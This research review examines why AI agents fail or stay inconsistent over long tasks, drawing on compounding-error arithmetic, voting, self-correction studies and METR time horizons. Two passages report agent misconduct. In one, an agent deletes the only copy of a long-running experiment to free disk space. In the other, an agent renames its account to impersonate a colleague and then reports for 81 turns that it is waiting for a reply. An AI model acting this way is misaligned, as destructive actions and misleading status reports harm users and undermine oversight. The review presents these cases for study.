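Random sampling is the easiest of these features to remove, but removing it does not always make a model consistent. When Laban and colleagues set GPT-4o to always choose the most likely token, it became almost consistent when given complete instructions, but not when the instructions arrived in pieces.

If an agent's most likely answer is wrong, this setting also makes it give that answer every time. Some randomness is useful, because comparing several attempts at a step can expose a mistake only if the attempts can differ.

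### The compounding argument

Writing one token at a time is a more serious suspect, because a model can't delete a token once it has produced it. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, built a well-known argument on this. In slides for a talk at Harvard, LeCun (2024) supposed that each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability:

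P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

The slide calls the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)". LeCun still called such models "doomed" in September 2025, according to the news site PPC Land.

The same arithmetic applies to an agent's steps. Step accuracy is the probability that an agent gets a single step of a longer task right. If it is p at every step and errors are independent, two steps succeed with probability p × p, three with p × p × p, and n with pⁿ. An agent with a step accuracy of 99% therefore completes 100 steps without error only 37% of the time, while one with 99.9% does so 90% of the time. Setting pⁿ equal to a required success rate s gives the longest task the agent can manage:

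n = ln s / ln p

An agent has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step, or 693 steps at 99.9%. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that this rise in accuracy looks trivial on a short test but makes tasks ten times as long feasible. The formula is compatible with incoherence being either lasting or a closing capability gap, depending on whether step accuracy keeps rising.

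The algebra is correct, but it assumes that errors are independent and that an agent never recovers from one. LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview (cited in Sawtell-Rickson, 2025, *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*). Suppose an agent gets 99% of its steps right on average, but all its errors fall in one run out of ten, where it gets every tenth step wrong. It then completes 90% of its 100-step runs without a mistake, rather than the 37% expected if errors were independent.

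Recovery changes the result even more. If an agent on course has a 1% chance of going off course at each step, and an agent off course has a 20% chance of getting back, then over a long run the agent is on course about 95% of the time (0.20 / (0.20 + 0.01)). That share doesn't shrink as the run gets longer. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026) proposes testing whether a model that includes recovery fits real systems better than LeCun's formula does, especially when the system has a checker. For example, software that checks mathematical proofs can reject an invalid step and let the language model try again.

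Everyday experience suggests that LeCun's assumptions are too pessimistic. Under his formula, an agent has at least an even chance of finishing a 100,000-token job only if no more than about 7 tokens per million contain a fatal error. Agents now finish jobs of that size, so either fatal errors are that rare or agents recover from most of their errors.

### Models repeat their own mistakes

Independence can also fail in a way that hurts the agent. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that matched common five-letter words to whole numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn, a model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, so any failure had to come from carrying out the steps.

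The researchers first tested Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which answered without a reasoning trace. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet within 15 turns, even the best had made a mistake in more than half its runs. With a constant step accuracy of 99%, that would have taken 69 turns. Larger models lasted longer. Making the sampling more or less random didn't change the trends.

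Accuracy might fall because the text gets longer or because it fills up with the model's own errors. To find out which, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. When all the earlier answers were correct, models with more than 200 billion parameters were still nearly perfect, so size largely solves the problem of longer text, at least over 100 turns. But accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers rose, including in the largest models.

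Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. A likely cause is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to continue text in the way it began. If the record is full of mistakes, the most natural continuation is another mistake, and larger models are, if anything, better at matching the preceding text.

Self-conditioning matters most in jobs that can survive a few errors, because when any error is fatal, the first one ends the run. A shop can survive one bad order, but not if each bad order makes the next more likely. Sinha and colleagues also read failed runs from three more realistic agent benchmarks. They judged that about 20% of the failures on GAIA, 33% on a shopping test and 48% on a test of household tasks resembled self-conditioning, as when an agent kept rewording the same useless search. These figures are rough because it is hard to tell which step in a run was wrong.

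Switching on reasoning removed the effect in Qwen3 models, which were as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer in the record was wrong as when every one was right. Asking ordinary models to reason step by step did not remove it, which suggests that the reinforcement learning behind the Qwen3 reasoning models made the difference. But the software also deletes those models' old reasoning traces after each turn, which may have helped them approach every turn afresh. The researchers could not separate the two explanations, because ordinary models stopped reasoning once their old traces were deleted.

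This result seems to conflict with the finding of Laban and colleagues that two reasoning models' performance declined as much as the others' when instructions arrived in pieces. The tasks probably explain the difference. A running total depends only on exact numbers that the model can look up again, and the Qwen3 models' traces did not refer back to their earlier answers. In Laban's conversations, a model had filled gaps with guesses and later had to work out which of them no longer held. Reasoning may keep a model from copying a wrong number but not from relying on a wrong assumption.

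### Limited context and memory

When a short record holds everything a task requires, the simplest remedy is to show the model less of its history. Sinha and colleagues kept only the most recent turns in the context window, and models without reasoning traces lasted considerably longer because the window contained fewer of their old mistakes. This works for a running total, since the latest total is all the model needs from earlier turns. But a shopkeeping agent that saw only its last ten messages would have no record of what it had promised a customer the week before.

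Long jobs need a way to keep information that no longer fits in the model's context window. A model may also overlook information that is still in the window, which is a separate weakness.

Newer models have largely stopped overlooking things, at least on retrieval tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a model released in 2026, reports results from a test in which the model must find the right item among eight similar ones in a text of 512,000 to 1 million tokens. Astra scored 96.3%, compared with 73.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Finding an item on request is easier than noticing, unprompted, that an old policy applies to a new order, so these scores probably overstate how well an agent uses its context in practice.

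When the context window is full, the model usually summarizes the work so far and continues from the summary, which is called compaction. OpenAI acknowledges that each summary can leave out details, such as why an attempted repair failed. Without that detail, an agent may try the same repair again. In Codex, OpenAI's programming scaffold, Astra can instead keep notes from one context window to the next and search the earlier windows for anything the notes omit.

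Agents also rely on notes to carry what they learn into later sessions, since the model itself doesn't improve with practice. External memory works only if the agent records the right things accurately and looks them up at the right time. Luna, the agent that ran a store in San Francisco, lost track of a policy it had written itself. A false note can do more harm than a missing one, because the agent will read it as fact in every later session.

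### Voting on every step

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) addressed compounding errors using the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Reasoning models that tried to write out the whole solution usually succeeded with five or six disks and failed with more. Meyerson and colleagues used 20 disks, which require 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves, and GPT-4.1-mini, a small model without a reasoning trace.

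They gave every move to a separate subagent, a fresh call to the model with its own context window and one small part of the job. Each subagent saw the overall strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returned the next move and the resulting position. The scaffold kept sampling answers until one was k votes ahead of every other. If the correct answer has probability p and competes with a single wrong one, it wins with probability:

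P(step correct) = pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

With p at 99%, a lead of three votes reduces the error rate from one step in a hundred to about one in a million. That would give a 34% chance of solving the whole puzzle without error, and a lead of four would give 99%. Without voting, the chance is practically zero. The remedy also scales fairly well, since the required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. At this accuracy, a lead of three is enough for a 95% chance of completing a thousand steps, and a lead of four for a million.

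GPT-4.1-mini made an error on roughly one step in a thousand, so the researchers used a lead of three, and the system solved the puzzle without any.

Voting works only if the attempts don't make the same mistake. Meyerson and colleagues found that a few positions caused far more errors than the rest for no apparent reason, and one needed 18 rounds of voting. They also found that answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong about 10% of the time, because the model's reasoning had become confused and circular. The scaffold discarded answers that were too long or in the wrong format. This barely changed the average error rate, but it reduced the number of steps on which the first two votes were both wrong.

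Sinha and colleagues had much less success with voting. When they took a majority vote at each turn of the running-total task, Gemma 3 improved only slightly. One plausible reason is that all their voters read the same history, including past mistakes, while Meyerson's subagents saw only the current position. Meyerson's result may therefore have depended as much on hiding the history as on voting.

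Voting lowers accuracy when the wrong answer is the more likely one. An agent that gets a step right 40% of the time will get it right only 23% of the time if it votes until one answer leads by three. Hägele and colleagues met the same limit when they averaged answers, which removed variance but left bias unchanged.

### Steps that nobody can check or undo

The Towers of Hanoi suits this method unusually well because the researchers supplied the strategy, every step was tiny, and two correct answers always matched exactly. A short conventional program could also solve the puzzle, but Meyerson and colleagues chose it to study long execution. They call dividing other problems into such small steps an open question. In an early experiment on multiplying large numbers, agents voted on how to split the problem as well as on the answers, with promising results.

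Much of a shopkeeper's work doesn't divide this way. Two good emails to a supplier will rarely match word for word, so another model has to judge whether they are equivalent, and it can be wrong too. A scaffold can't immediately check whether a decision about what to stock is right. Thirty subagents might also all make the mistake of giving a persuasive customer a discount, and voting wouldn't catch it. Dividing the work also means that the subagent that orders stock won't have a record of what another promised a customer unless the scaffold passes it on.

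Irreversible steps limit an agent's ability to recover from mistakes. A programming agent can undo a faulty change after a test fails, but a shop's agent that approves a mistaken payment can't reverse it by trying again. The compounding formula then applies in full, so an agent that takes 1,000 irreversible actions, each with 99.9% accuracy, has only a 37% chance of making no mistake. The remedies therefore work best in fields like programming, where agents can run tests and restore earlier versions, and worst in work like running Anthropic's shop.

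### What a model can do in a single pass

A model produces each token in one pass through its layers, which limits how many calculations it can do in sequence. A reasoning trace gets around this limit because the model can write down an intermediate result and use it in the next pass. Sinha and colleagues measured the effect by giving models many words at once and asking for the total of their numbers. Without a reasoning trace, none of the models they tested could reliably handle more than six words. With one, Gemini 2.5 Pro handled 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176, each with at least 80% accuracy. By the compounding formula, the gap between Gemini and GPT-5 corresponds to a difference in step accuracy of only 99.8% versus 99.99%.

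A model that can do more in a single pass needs fewer written steps and has fewer chances to write down a mistake that it will later build on. Subramani, in a post on LessWrong, tested this ability in GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol with questions that chain several facts together. The models had to answer at once, and OpenAI's records showed no reasoning tokens. One set of questions asks for the inventor after whom an airport is named, then for the chemical element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in the inventor's surname. The versions differ in how much the model has to work out before it reaches the airport:

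| The question identifies the airport as serving | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The capital farthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The capital farthest down the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The capital farthest down the longest river through Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Astra's accuracy falls with every added link, much as the compounding argument predicts, but from a far higher starting point. Subramani estimates that Astra can chain four or five such links in one pass, compared with two or three for Sol. The study is small, with 24 questions and usually 20 attempts at each.

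The estimated jump is even larger when measured in human working time. Subramani cites early indications that Astra has a time horizon of about 30 minutes without a reasoning trace, up from two or three minutes for earlier models. The figure is very uncertain because Astra gets nearly everything right on many of the available tests. The tests alone imply a horizon of two and a half hours, but adding ten imaginary tests, with tasks of 2 to 96 hours that Astra always fails, lowers it to about 19 minutes. The estimate also doesn't apply to every kind of task. Astra usually gets Subramani's hardest airport question wrong, though a person who knew the relevant facts could answer it in under two minutes.

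The improvement seems to come from both training and architecture. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026), a study from OpenAI, reports that ability without a reasoning trace rises as models get better at predicting text in the first stage of training, and with some architectural changes. According to press reports that OpenAI has not confirmed, Astra is a looped transformer, which sends its intermediate results through the same layers more than once before it produces a token. Raschka, who writes about model design, thinks this is likely but gives most of the credit for Astra's performance to better training methods and data. The limit on ability without a reasoning trace has risen a lot even though models still write one token at a time, so it is less fixed by the architecture than it appeared.

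### Scaffold or training?

A comparison by the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs benchmarks of general reasoning, separates the two most clearly. Its ARC-AGI-3 test consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so an agent has to discover the rules and the goal. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for the same model in two scaffolds. One carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The other, which uses OpenAI's own tools, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compacts long conversations.

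| Reasoning effort | Notes only | Reasoning kept, long conversations compacted |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the same model, the better scaffold removed nearly all the remaining failures. It did so even when the model did no reasoning, so much of the benefit probably came from keeping the earlier conversation. On games both scaffolds solved, the better one also used 49% fewer tokens, presumably because the model did not have to work out the same things again.

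Training still accounts for a large part of the progress. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8% on this test, far below Astra's score with notes alone. Training or size also brought the gains in retrieval from long texts and in single-pass ability, and training is the likelier explanation for the disappearance of self-conditioning. In the million-step result, by contrast, Meyerson and colleagues left a small model unchanged and got all the improvement from the scaffold.

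The model and its scaffold are becoming harder to tell apart. Raschka notes that developers usually train a model with one main scaffold in mind and design that scaffold around the model's strengths, so a neutral scaffold may understate what the model can do. Some scaffolding is also a temporary substitute for training. Raschka passes on advice to delete some of the instruction files that programmers wrote for older models, because newer models need less guidance and the old instructions can make them perform worse.

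The near-perfect scores come from games with fixed rules and definite goals, as ARC Prize stresses. A scaffold that preserves everything the model has learned about such a game gives it nearly all it needs to win. If the agent were running a shop, the same scaffold would preserve its bad assumptions along with its good ones, and there would be no final level to show which assumptions were bad.

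## Can agents notice and correct their own mistakes?

An agent on a long job will make mistakes, so its success depends partly on how many it finds and fixes. It may find them through outside feedback, such as a failed test, an error message from a tool or a comment from another model. It may also find them by rereading its work and thinking again without outside feedback, which researchers call intrinsic self-correction.

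Outside feedback makes mistakes easier to correct because it adds information that the agent lacked when it made them. If Anthropic's shopkeeper agent quotes a price below cost and its software returns the wholesale price, the agent only has to compare two numbers. Without that feedback, it must find the mistake using the same knowledge, and often the same false assumption, that led to the mistake. It must also judge whether it made a mistake at all, and if it judges wrongly, it can replace a good answer with a bad one.

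### What checking is worth

Suppose an agent gets each step wrong with probability e, then catches and repairs each error with probability c. The share of steps that stay wrong is:

Uncorrected error rate = e(1 − c)

If e is 1% and c is 0.9, the rate falls to 0.1%, the same gain as making the model ten times as accurate. But checking can also do damage. If the agent turns a right step into a wrong one with probability d, the rate becomes:

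Error rate after checking = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)d

The table applies this to a 100-step task, using the compounding formula and an initial error rate of 1%.

| | Wrong steps per 1,000 | Chance of 100 steps without a lasting error |
|---|---|---|
| No checking | 10 | 37% |
| Repairs 90% of errors, spoils nothing | 1 | 90% |
| Repairs 90%, spoils 1 right step in 1,000 | 2 | 82% |
| Repairs 90%, spoils 1 right step in 100 | 11 | 33% |

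In the last row, an agent that repairs nine errors in ten still ends up with more errors than one that never checks, because it has far more right steps to spoil than wrong ones to repair. Checking helps only if it repairs more steps than it spoils, which means ec must be greater than (1 − e)d. At that repair rate, an agent that errs once in 100 steps benefits from checking only if it spoils fewer than about one right step in 110. For an agent that errs once in 1,000 steps, the limit is about one in 1,100. More accurate agents therefore need to be better at judging when a step should be left unchanged.

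The value of c also depends on how often the agent repairs the errors it notices. An agent that notices 90% of its errors but repairs half of those has a c of 0.45 and a 58% chance of completing the 100 steps.

### Early experiments

Two methods seemed to show that models could improve their own work. In *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), an agent wrote down what went wrong after each failed attempt and read its latest notes before trying again. It completed 130 of 134 household tasks in a text-based simulation. The method also solved 91% of a standard set of short programming problems, compared with 80% for GPT-4 alone. In *Self-Refine* (2023), a single model drafted an answer, criticized it and revised it, with no extra training.

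Much of Reflexion's success depended on outside feedback. The household simulation signaled when a task was complete, and in a question-answering test, a program checked the agent's answer against the correct one after each attempt and gave the agent the result.

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested models without such help. The models answered a question, reviewed their answer and then answered again. GPT-4's accuracy on school arithmetic problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of review and to 89% after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy on common-sense questions fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round. When a program stopped the review as soon as the answer was right, GPT-3.5's accuracy on arithmetic rose from 75.9% to 84.3%. The program reduced d to zero, but it needed the correct answers, which users don't have when they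 need a model to find them.

Huang and colleagues also found a simpler explanation for one of Self-Refine's gains, a rise from 44% to 67% on a writing task. The request for criticism contained instructions that the original prompt had left out. When the original prompt included those instructions, the first draft scored 81.8%, and revision lowered the score to 75.1%.

Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues reviewed the research in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024) and found no reliable evidence that prompting alone enabled self-correction on general tasks. It did so only on a few unusually suitable tasks, such as those where a model can check each part of its answer separately. Self-correction also worked with reliable outside feedback or large-scale training. The main obstacle was producing good criticism.

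### What training changed

Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, first trained a model on examples of corrected answers, but this brought little improvement. The model either learned to repair the mistakes in the examples but not the ones it now made itself, or learned to give its best answer first and then change almost nothing.

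They had more success with reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts. They first trained the model to improve its second attempt while keeping the first close to what the original model would have written, so that there were still mistakes to correct. They then rewarded both attempts, with a bonus when the second improved on the first. The table shows what changed between the two attempts, as a share of all the mathematics problems.

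| | Original model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer repaired | 4.6% | 5.8% |
| Right answer spoiled | 15.8% | 1.4% |
| Change in accuracy | −11.2 points | +4.4 points |

The trained model repaired only slightly more answers than the original. Nearly all the improvement came from leaving right answers alone.

The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its model R1-Zero by rewarding it only for correct answers in the right format. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) recounts that during training the model began to reconsider what it had already written, often after a word such as "wait" or "alternatively", even though DeepSeek didn't directly reward this. A language model still can't delete a token, but a model with this habit can write a correction and continue from there.

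Models without such training often correct a mistake only when somebody else seems to have made it. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer, then compared how often the model reached the right result:

Blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after its own error / accuracy after the user's error)

A model's blind spot is the percentage by which its recovery rate falls when an error is its own rather than the user's. For example, a model that recovers from 80% of the user's errors and 28% of its own has a blind spot of 65%. The average for 14 open models without reasoning traces was 64.5%. Reasoning models had a small blind spot, and some did slightly better with their own errors. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot of the models without reasoning traces by 89%, so they were often able to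 correct their errors but didn't.

Tsui traces the problem to training data, since most ordinary examples of good answers contain no corrections. Training one small model on 5,306 examples with corrections reduced its blind spot by 76%. Fewer than 2% of those examples were about mathematics, but the improvement appeared on mathematics problems. This is evidence that models can learn checking as a general habit, which the closing-gap view requires.

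The 64.5% figure comes from planted errors and probably exaggerates the problem in normal use. When Tsui showed models their own natural mistakes as if someone else had made them, the models caught only 4% to 11%. They may have lacked the knowledge to catch the rest. Still, agents seem to share the weakness. *ReflectPO* (2026) cites a benchmark on which agents were worse at detecting and repairing their own errors than at recognizing errors from outside.

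### How agents recover on real tasks

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of long runs, examined 2,518 runs in programming, terminal use and science. Human annotators marked the first mistake in each run. Agents completed the task after that mistake in only 30.5% of runs, and they never noticed the mistake in 38.5%. When nothing had visibly broken, they caught it in about one run in seven.

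The averages combine very different results from different kinds of work. Programming agents overlooked 76% of their first mistakes but still solved the task 72% of the time, because failed tests revealed mistakes the agents had missed. Agents working in a terminal usually noticed their first mistake but solved only 19% of their tasks. Rahman and colleagues attribute this to poorer feedback, though the terminal tasks may also have been harder. Science agents were poor at both noticing and correcting their mistakes.

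Tests give feedback only on what they measure. In one run counted as solved, an agent ran out of disk space and deleted the only copy of a long-running experiment to make room.

Agents also differ in how they respond to feedback. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 1,794 programming runs by models from 2025, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Error signals appeared about equally often in successful and failed runs, but agents acted on at least one signal in 92% of the successful runs and only 37% of the failed ones. Most of the successful runs (71%) included a recovery from at least one error.

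The most wasteful response was to repair the wrong thing, which agents did in 24% of failed runs. It used up 39% of the steps they took after the run could no longer succeed. Some errors also produced no visible sign until much later. One agent tried to move into a project's folder, took the lack of a reply as success, and built an entire website in the wrong place before an error message appeared 21 steps later.

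*When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reports higher recovery rates, partly because it counts an error as repaired even if the agent later fails the task. Agents repaired 54.8% of their errors in desktop applications and 32.8% on websites, usually within two or three steps. On desktop tasks where every model made errors, Claude 3.7 Sonnet repaired 43.8% and the later Claude Sonnet 4.5 repaired 64.4%. This supports the view that the gap is closing, but the two models made different errors, and the newer model's may have been easier to repair.

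Agents completed 60% of the runs in which they repaired every error, but 18% of those in which they repaired only some, about the same as when they repaired none.

### Errors that look like normal results

Errors are hardest for agents to catch when nothing signals them. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) planted faults in the tools of six models. Some tools returned an explicit error message, while others returned a plausible but wrong value, such as a number altered by 20% to 60%. Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an error message and 58.8% of trials with a wrong value.

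Agents also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials with no planted fault, so the second figure is less impressive than it looks. Some of these reports may have been about real errors elsewhere in the test environment. The rest were false alarms, which do harm if the agent then changes something that was correct. Telling agents to check every result did not improve detection.

Kraishan also compared reasoning models with models from the same family that did not reason at length. The reasoning models noticed faults 9 percentage points less often and changed their plans 10 points more often, but there was no clear difference in how often they recovered. Their reasoning was limited to 2,048 tokens, so a larger budget might have helped.

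In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had a language model annotate 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of the runs, the record held evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. When agents did replan, they typically changed the next action but kept the false belief that had caused the error. The sample included only failed runs, so it does not show how often correction works.

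The same paper describes an agent that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some files were. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent its remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. The agent stuck to its goal throughout, and it could have found out why no answer came by checking the recipient's name.

### When more reflection does not help

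Reasoning models reflect a great deal, but *First Try Matters* (2025) found that most of this reflection confirms the answer a model has already reached. It also found that models reflect more on easy problems than on hard ones. In *FoE* (2026), models corrected fewer errors when they continued to further solutions after their first. They increasingly kept a mistake or only appeared to correct it, so the extra text could make a wrong answer look better supported.

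Reflection can also lead a model to abandon a correct answer. *RiskCueBench* (2026) asked models to predict danger from the early part of a video, and self-correction lowered their accuracy by 15 to 26 percentage points. Models often replaced a correct first judgment with speculation because the video didn't contain enough evidence. The longer, more scattered reasoning in the *Hot Mess* experiments may partly come from the same problem.

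How often a model reflects matters too. In *Forgetting as a Feature* (2026), software made a model reconsider whenever its confidence fell below a threshold. On school arithmetic, a strict threshold missed errors and a loose one caused harmful changes, which is the trade-off between c and d. *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection* (2026) reports that training on a model's own successful criticisms made its corrections more useful. Very small models gained little, however, and there was still some risk of altering valid steps.

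The remaining errors may also become harder to correct as models improve. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), GPT-3.5 corrected 68% of its errors over three rounds of review, while a stronger DeepSeek model corrected about 20%. Calculation slips made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors but only 22% of DeepSeek's. An arithmetic slip is easier to find by rereading than a misunderstanding of the problem. If this pattern holds for newer models, review will remove mostly random errors and leave the systematic ones.

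### More consistent, more accurate or both?

When an agent has a reliable outside check, correcting its mistakes improves both its success rate and its consistency. Suppose an agent completes a programming task in 80% of runs, and tests let it repair nine in ten of its failures. It will then succeed in 98% of runs, and its run-to-run consistency, measured as (2p − 1)² where p is the success rate, will rise from 0.36 to 0.92.

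Reflection alone can make a model less accurate and less consistent. The original model in Kumar's experiment changed 30% of its right answers to wrong ones. If it made these changes at random, then on a question it always got right at first, it would end up right in only seven runs out of ten, and its consistency would fall from 1 to 0.16. Training has largely removed this problem in mathematics, where a model can redo a calculation and developers can score the result. Reflection now tends to make models more accurate and more consistent there.

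In work without such checks, reflection may make an agent more consistent without making it more accurate. A shopkeeping agent that wrongly believes deliveries take two days can reread its notes every morning, find that its orders match them, and still run out of stock every week. More reflection won't help until the agent sees evidence that contradicts its notes, such as a delivery date from the wholesaler. It then has to correct the belief as well as the next order.

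A second model could catch some of the mistakes an agent misses, but general-purpose models are not yet good at this. The best of the six that Rahman and colleagues tested found the first mistake in fewer than a third of long runs. A much smaller model that they trained for the purpose did better. When it chose among several completed attempts at each terminal task, success rose from 81.8% to 90.2%. On scientific tasks, which its training had not covered, success rose only from 50.1% to 53.2%. In a shop, such a checker would have to catch a bad order before the agent sent it.

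## What do rising task time horizons show about coherence?

An agent that repairs its mistakes can finish longer jobs. The best-known measure of the length of job an agent can finish is the time horizon, which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced in March 2025. Horizons have risen steeply since then, which supporters of the closing-gap view take as evidence that agents are becoming more coherent. But an agent may also finish a task that takes a person all day because it already knows how, so a longer horizon can reflect knowledge as well as coherence.

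### From human hours to a horizon

METR first times people on its tasks. According to its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt tasks that a program can score. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that one engineer finishes in an hour and another in four hours counts as a two-hour task. These people generally get the same instructions as the agents and don't know the project beforehand. A two-hour task is therefore about two hours of work for a new hire or a freelancer, and somebody who knew the code well would be faster.

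METR then runs each agent six times on every task, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating. Finally, it fits a logistic curve that predicts success from human time:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon, the task length at which the curve crosses 80%, is h × 4^(−1/β). METR found a 50% horizon of 137 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes for GPT-5, as tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform*. On this curve, those two figures imply a β of about 0.8 and a 26% chance that GPT-5 succeeds at an eight-hour task.

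The 80% horizon comes from the same fitted curve as the 50% horizon. METR (2026) notes that this curve has only two parameters, so it can't fit success rates on easy and hard tasks independently. If an agent gets better at very hard tasks, the curve flattens, which can lower its 80% horizon even if the agent does no worse on easy tasks.

### The trend

METR's first analysis found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It was about 4 minutes for GPT-4, from 2023, and a little under an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, puts the horizon at about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about twelve for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later.

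METR updated the chart on November 20, 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that horizons now double about every 3.6 months and that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. At that rate, the horizon grows about tenfold in a year, compared with about 3.3 times when it doubles every seven months.

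### A half-life for agents

In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation for METR's curves. Suppose an agent has the same small chance of fatal failure in every minute of a task, counted in human minutes. Its chance of success then halves each time the task grows by a fixed amount, much as a radioactive sample decays:

P(success) = (1/2)^(t/h)

An agent with a half-life of two hours completes half of all two-hour tasks, a quarter of four-hour tasks and an eighth of six-hour tasks. This is the same compounding formula, with task length measured in minutes of human work instead of steps.

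The model predicts that an agent's 80% horizon is log₂(1/0.8), or 0.32, times its 50% horizon, and that its 99% horizon is about 1/69 of its 50% horizon. An agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would be 99% reliable only on tasks of up to 35 minutes.

The table compares the predicted 80% horizons with METR's figures. The Claude 3.7 Sonnet figures come from *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), and those for o3 and GPT-5 come from tdo. The Opus 4.6 figures are METR's from February 2026, before it corrected an error in its fitting.

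| Agent | 50% horizon | 80% horizon predicted by a constant failure rate | 80% horizon from METR's curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55 min | 18 min | 20 min |
| o3 | 92 min | 30 min | 20 min |
| GPT-5 | 137 min | 44 min | 25 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 870 min | 280 min | 63 min |

The model, which assumes a constant failure rate, fits Claude 3.7 Sonnet well but the later agents badly. GPT-5 succeeds less often on short tasks than its half-life predicts, and more often on long ones. At a constant failure rate, it would have only a 9% chance of completing an eight-hour task.

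Time horizons give mixed support to the Princeton finding that reliability lags behind accuracy. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon grew about sixteenfold and the 80% horizon only about threefold, though the flattening effect that METR describes could account for some of that difference. METR considers the long-run trends at 50% and 80% very similar, and the ratio between the two horizons was already as large for GPT-4 as for GPT-5.

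Nobody has measured a 99% horizon. METR says this would take many more tasks, all very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result. Extending GPT-5's fitted curve to 99% gives a horizon of about half a minute, while the half-life model gives two minutes. Either figure would be a serious limitation for a business that lets an agent make payments without supervision.

### Luck or difficulty?

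GPT-5 performs consistently on most tasks near its 50% time horizon, the task length at which it is expected to succeed half the time. METR looked at tasks close to that horizon, which take people between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 succeeded in all six runs on about a third of them, failed in all six on about another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had had a 50% chance of success on every task, all six runs would have agreed on only about 3% of them.

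Most of the uncertainty at the horizon is therefore about which tasks an agent can do. Suppose GPT-5 succeeds half the time, on average, on the tasks with mixed results. Then out of every 100 failed runs, about 67 are on tasks it always fails and 33 are on mixed tasks. At most half of those 33, or about 17, would succeed on a second attempt. Error-incoherence, as Hägele and colleagues define it, would then be at most 0.17 on these tasks, so the failures would be mostly systematic.

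These results may overstate how consistent agents are, for two reasons. An agent with a 90% chance of success on a task will complete all six runs about half the time, so GPT-5 probably has a real risk of failing some of the tasks it "always" completed. Pass-or-fail scores also don't distinguish an agent that makes the same mistake in all six runs from one that fails in six different ways, so an agent could look consistent here but incoherent to anyone who read the runs.

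The pattern also holds for many models other than GPT-5. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalyzed METR's public results for 26 models on 228 tasks. If an agent's chance of success depended only on how long a task takes a human, the runs should have all succeeded or all failed in about 60% of the sets of repeated runs. They did so in 83%.

Agents still fail some tasks that they can sometimes complete. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, cites an analysis by Merlet Echavarría of the task length at which four runs in a row have an even chance of all succeeding. This length is about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon. That ratio falls between two extremes. If the task alone determined success, the two lengths would be equal. If all tasks of the same length were equally hard and agents failed at a constant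 rate, the four-run length would be four times shorter.

This suggests that time horizons rise largely because agents learn to do tasks they had always failed, and then succeed at them every time. Greater consistency on tasks they could already sometimes do probably contributes less.

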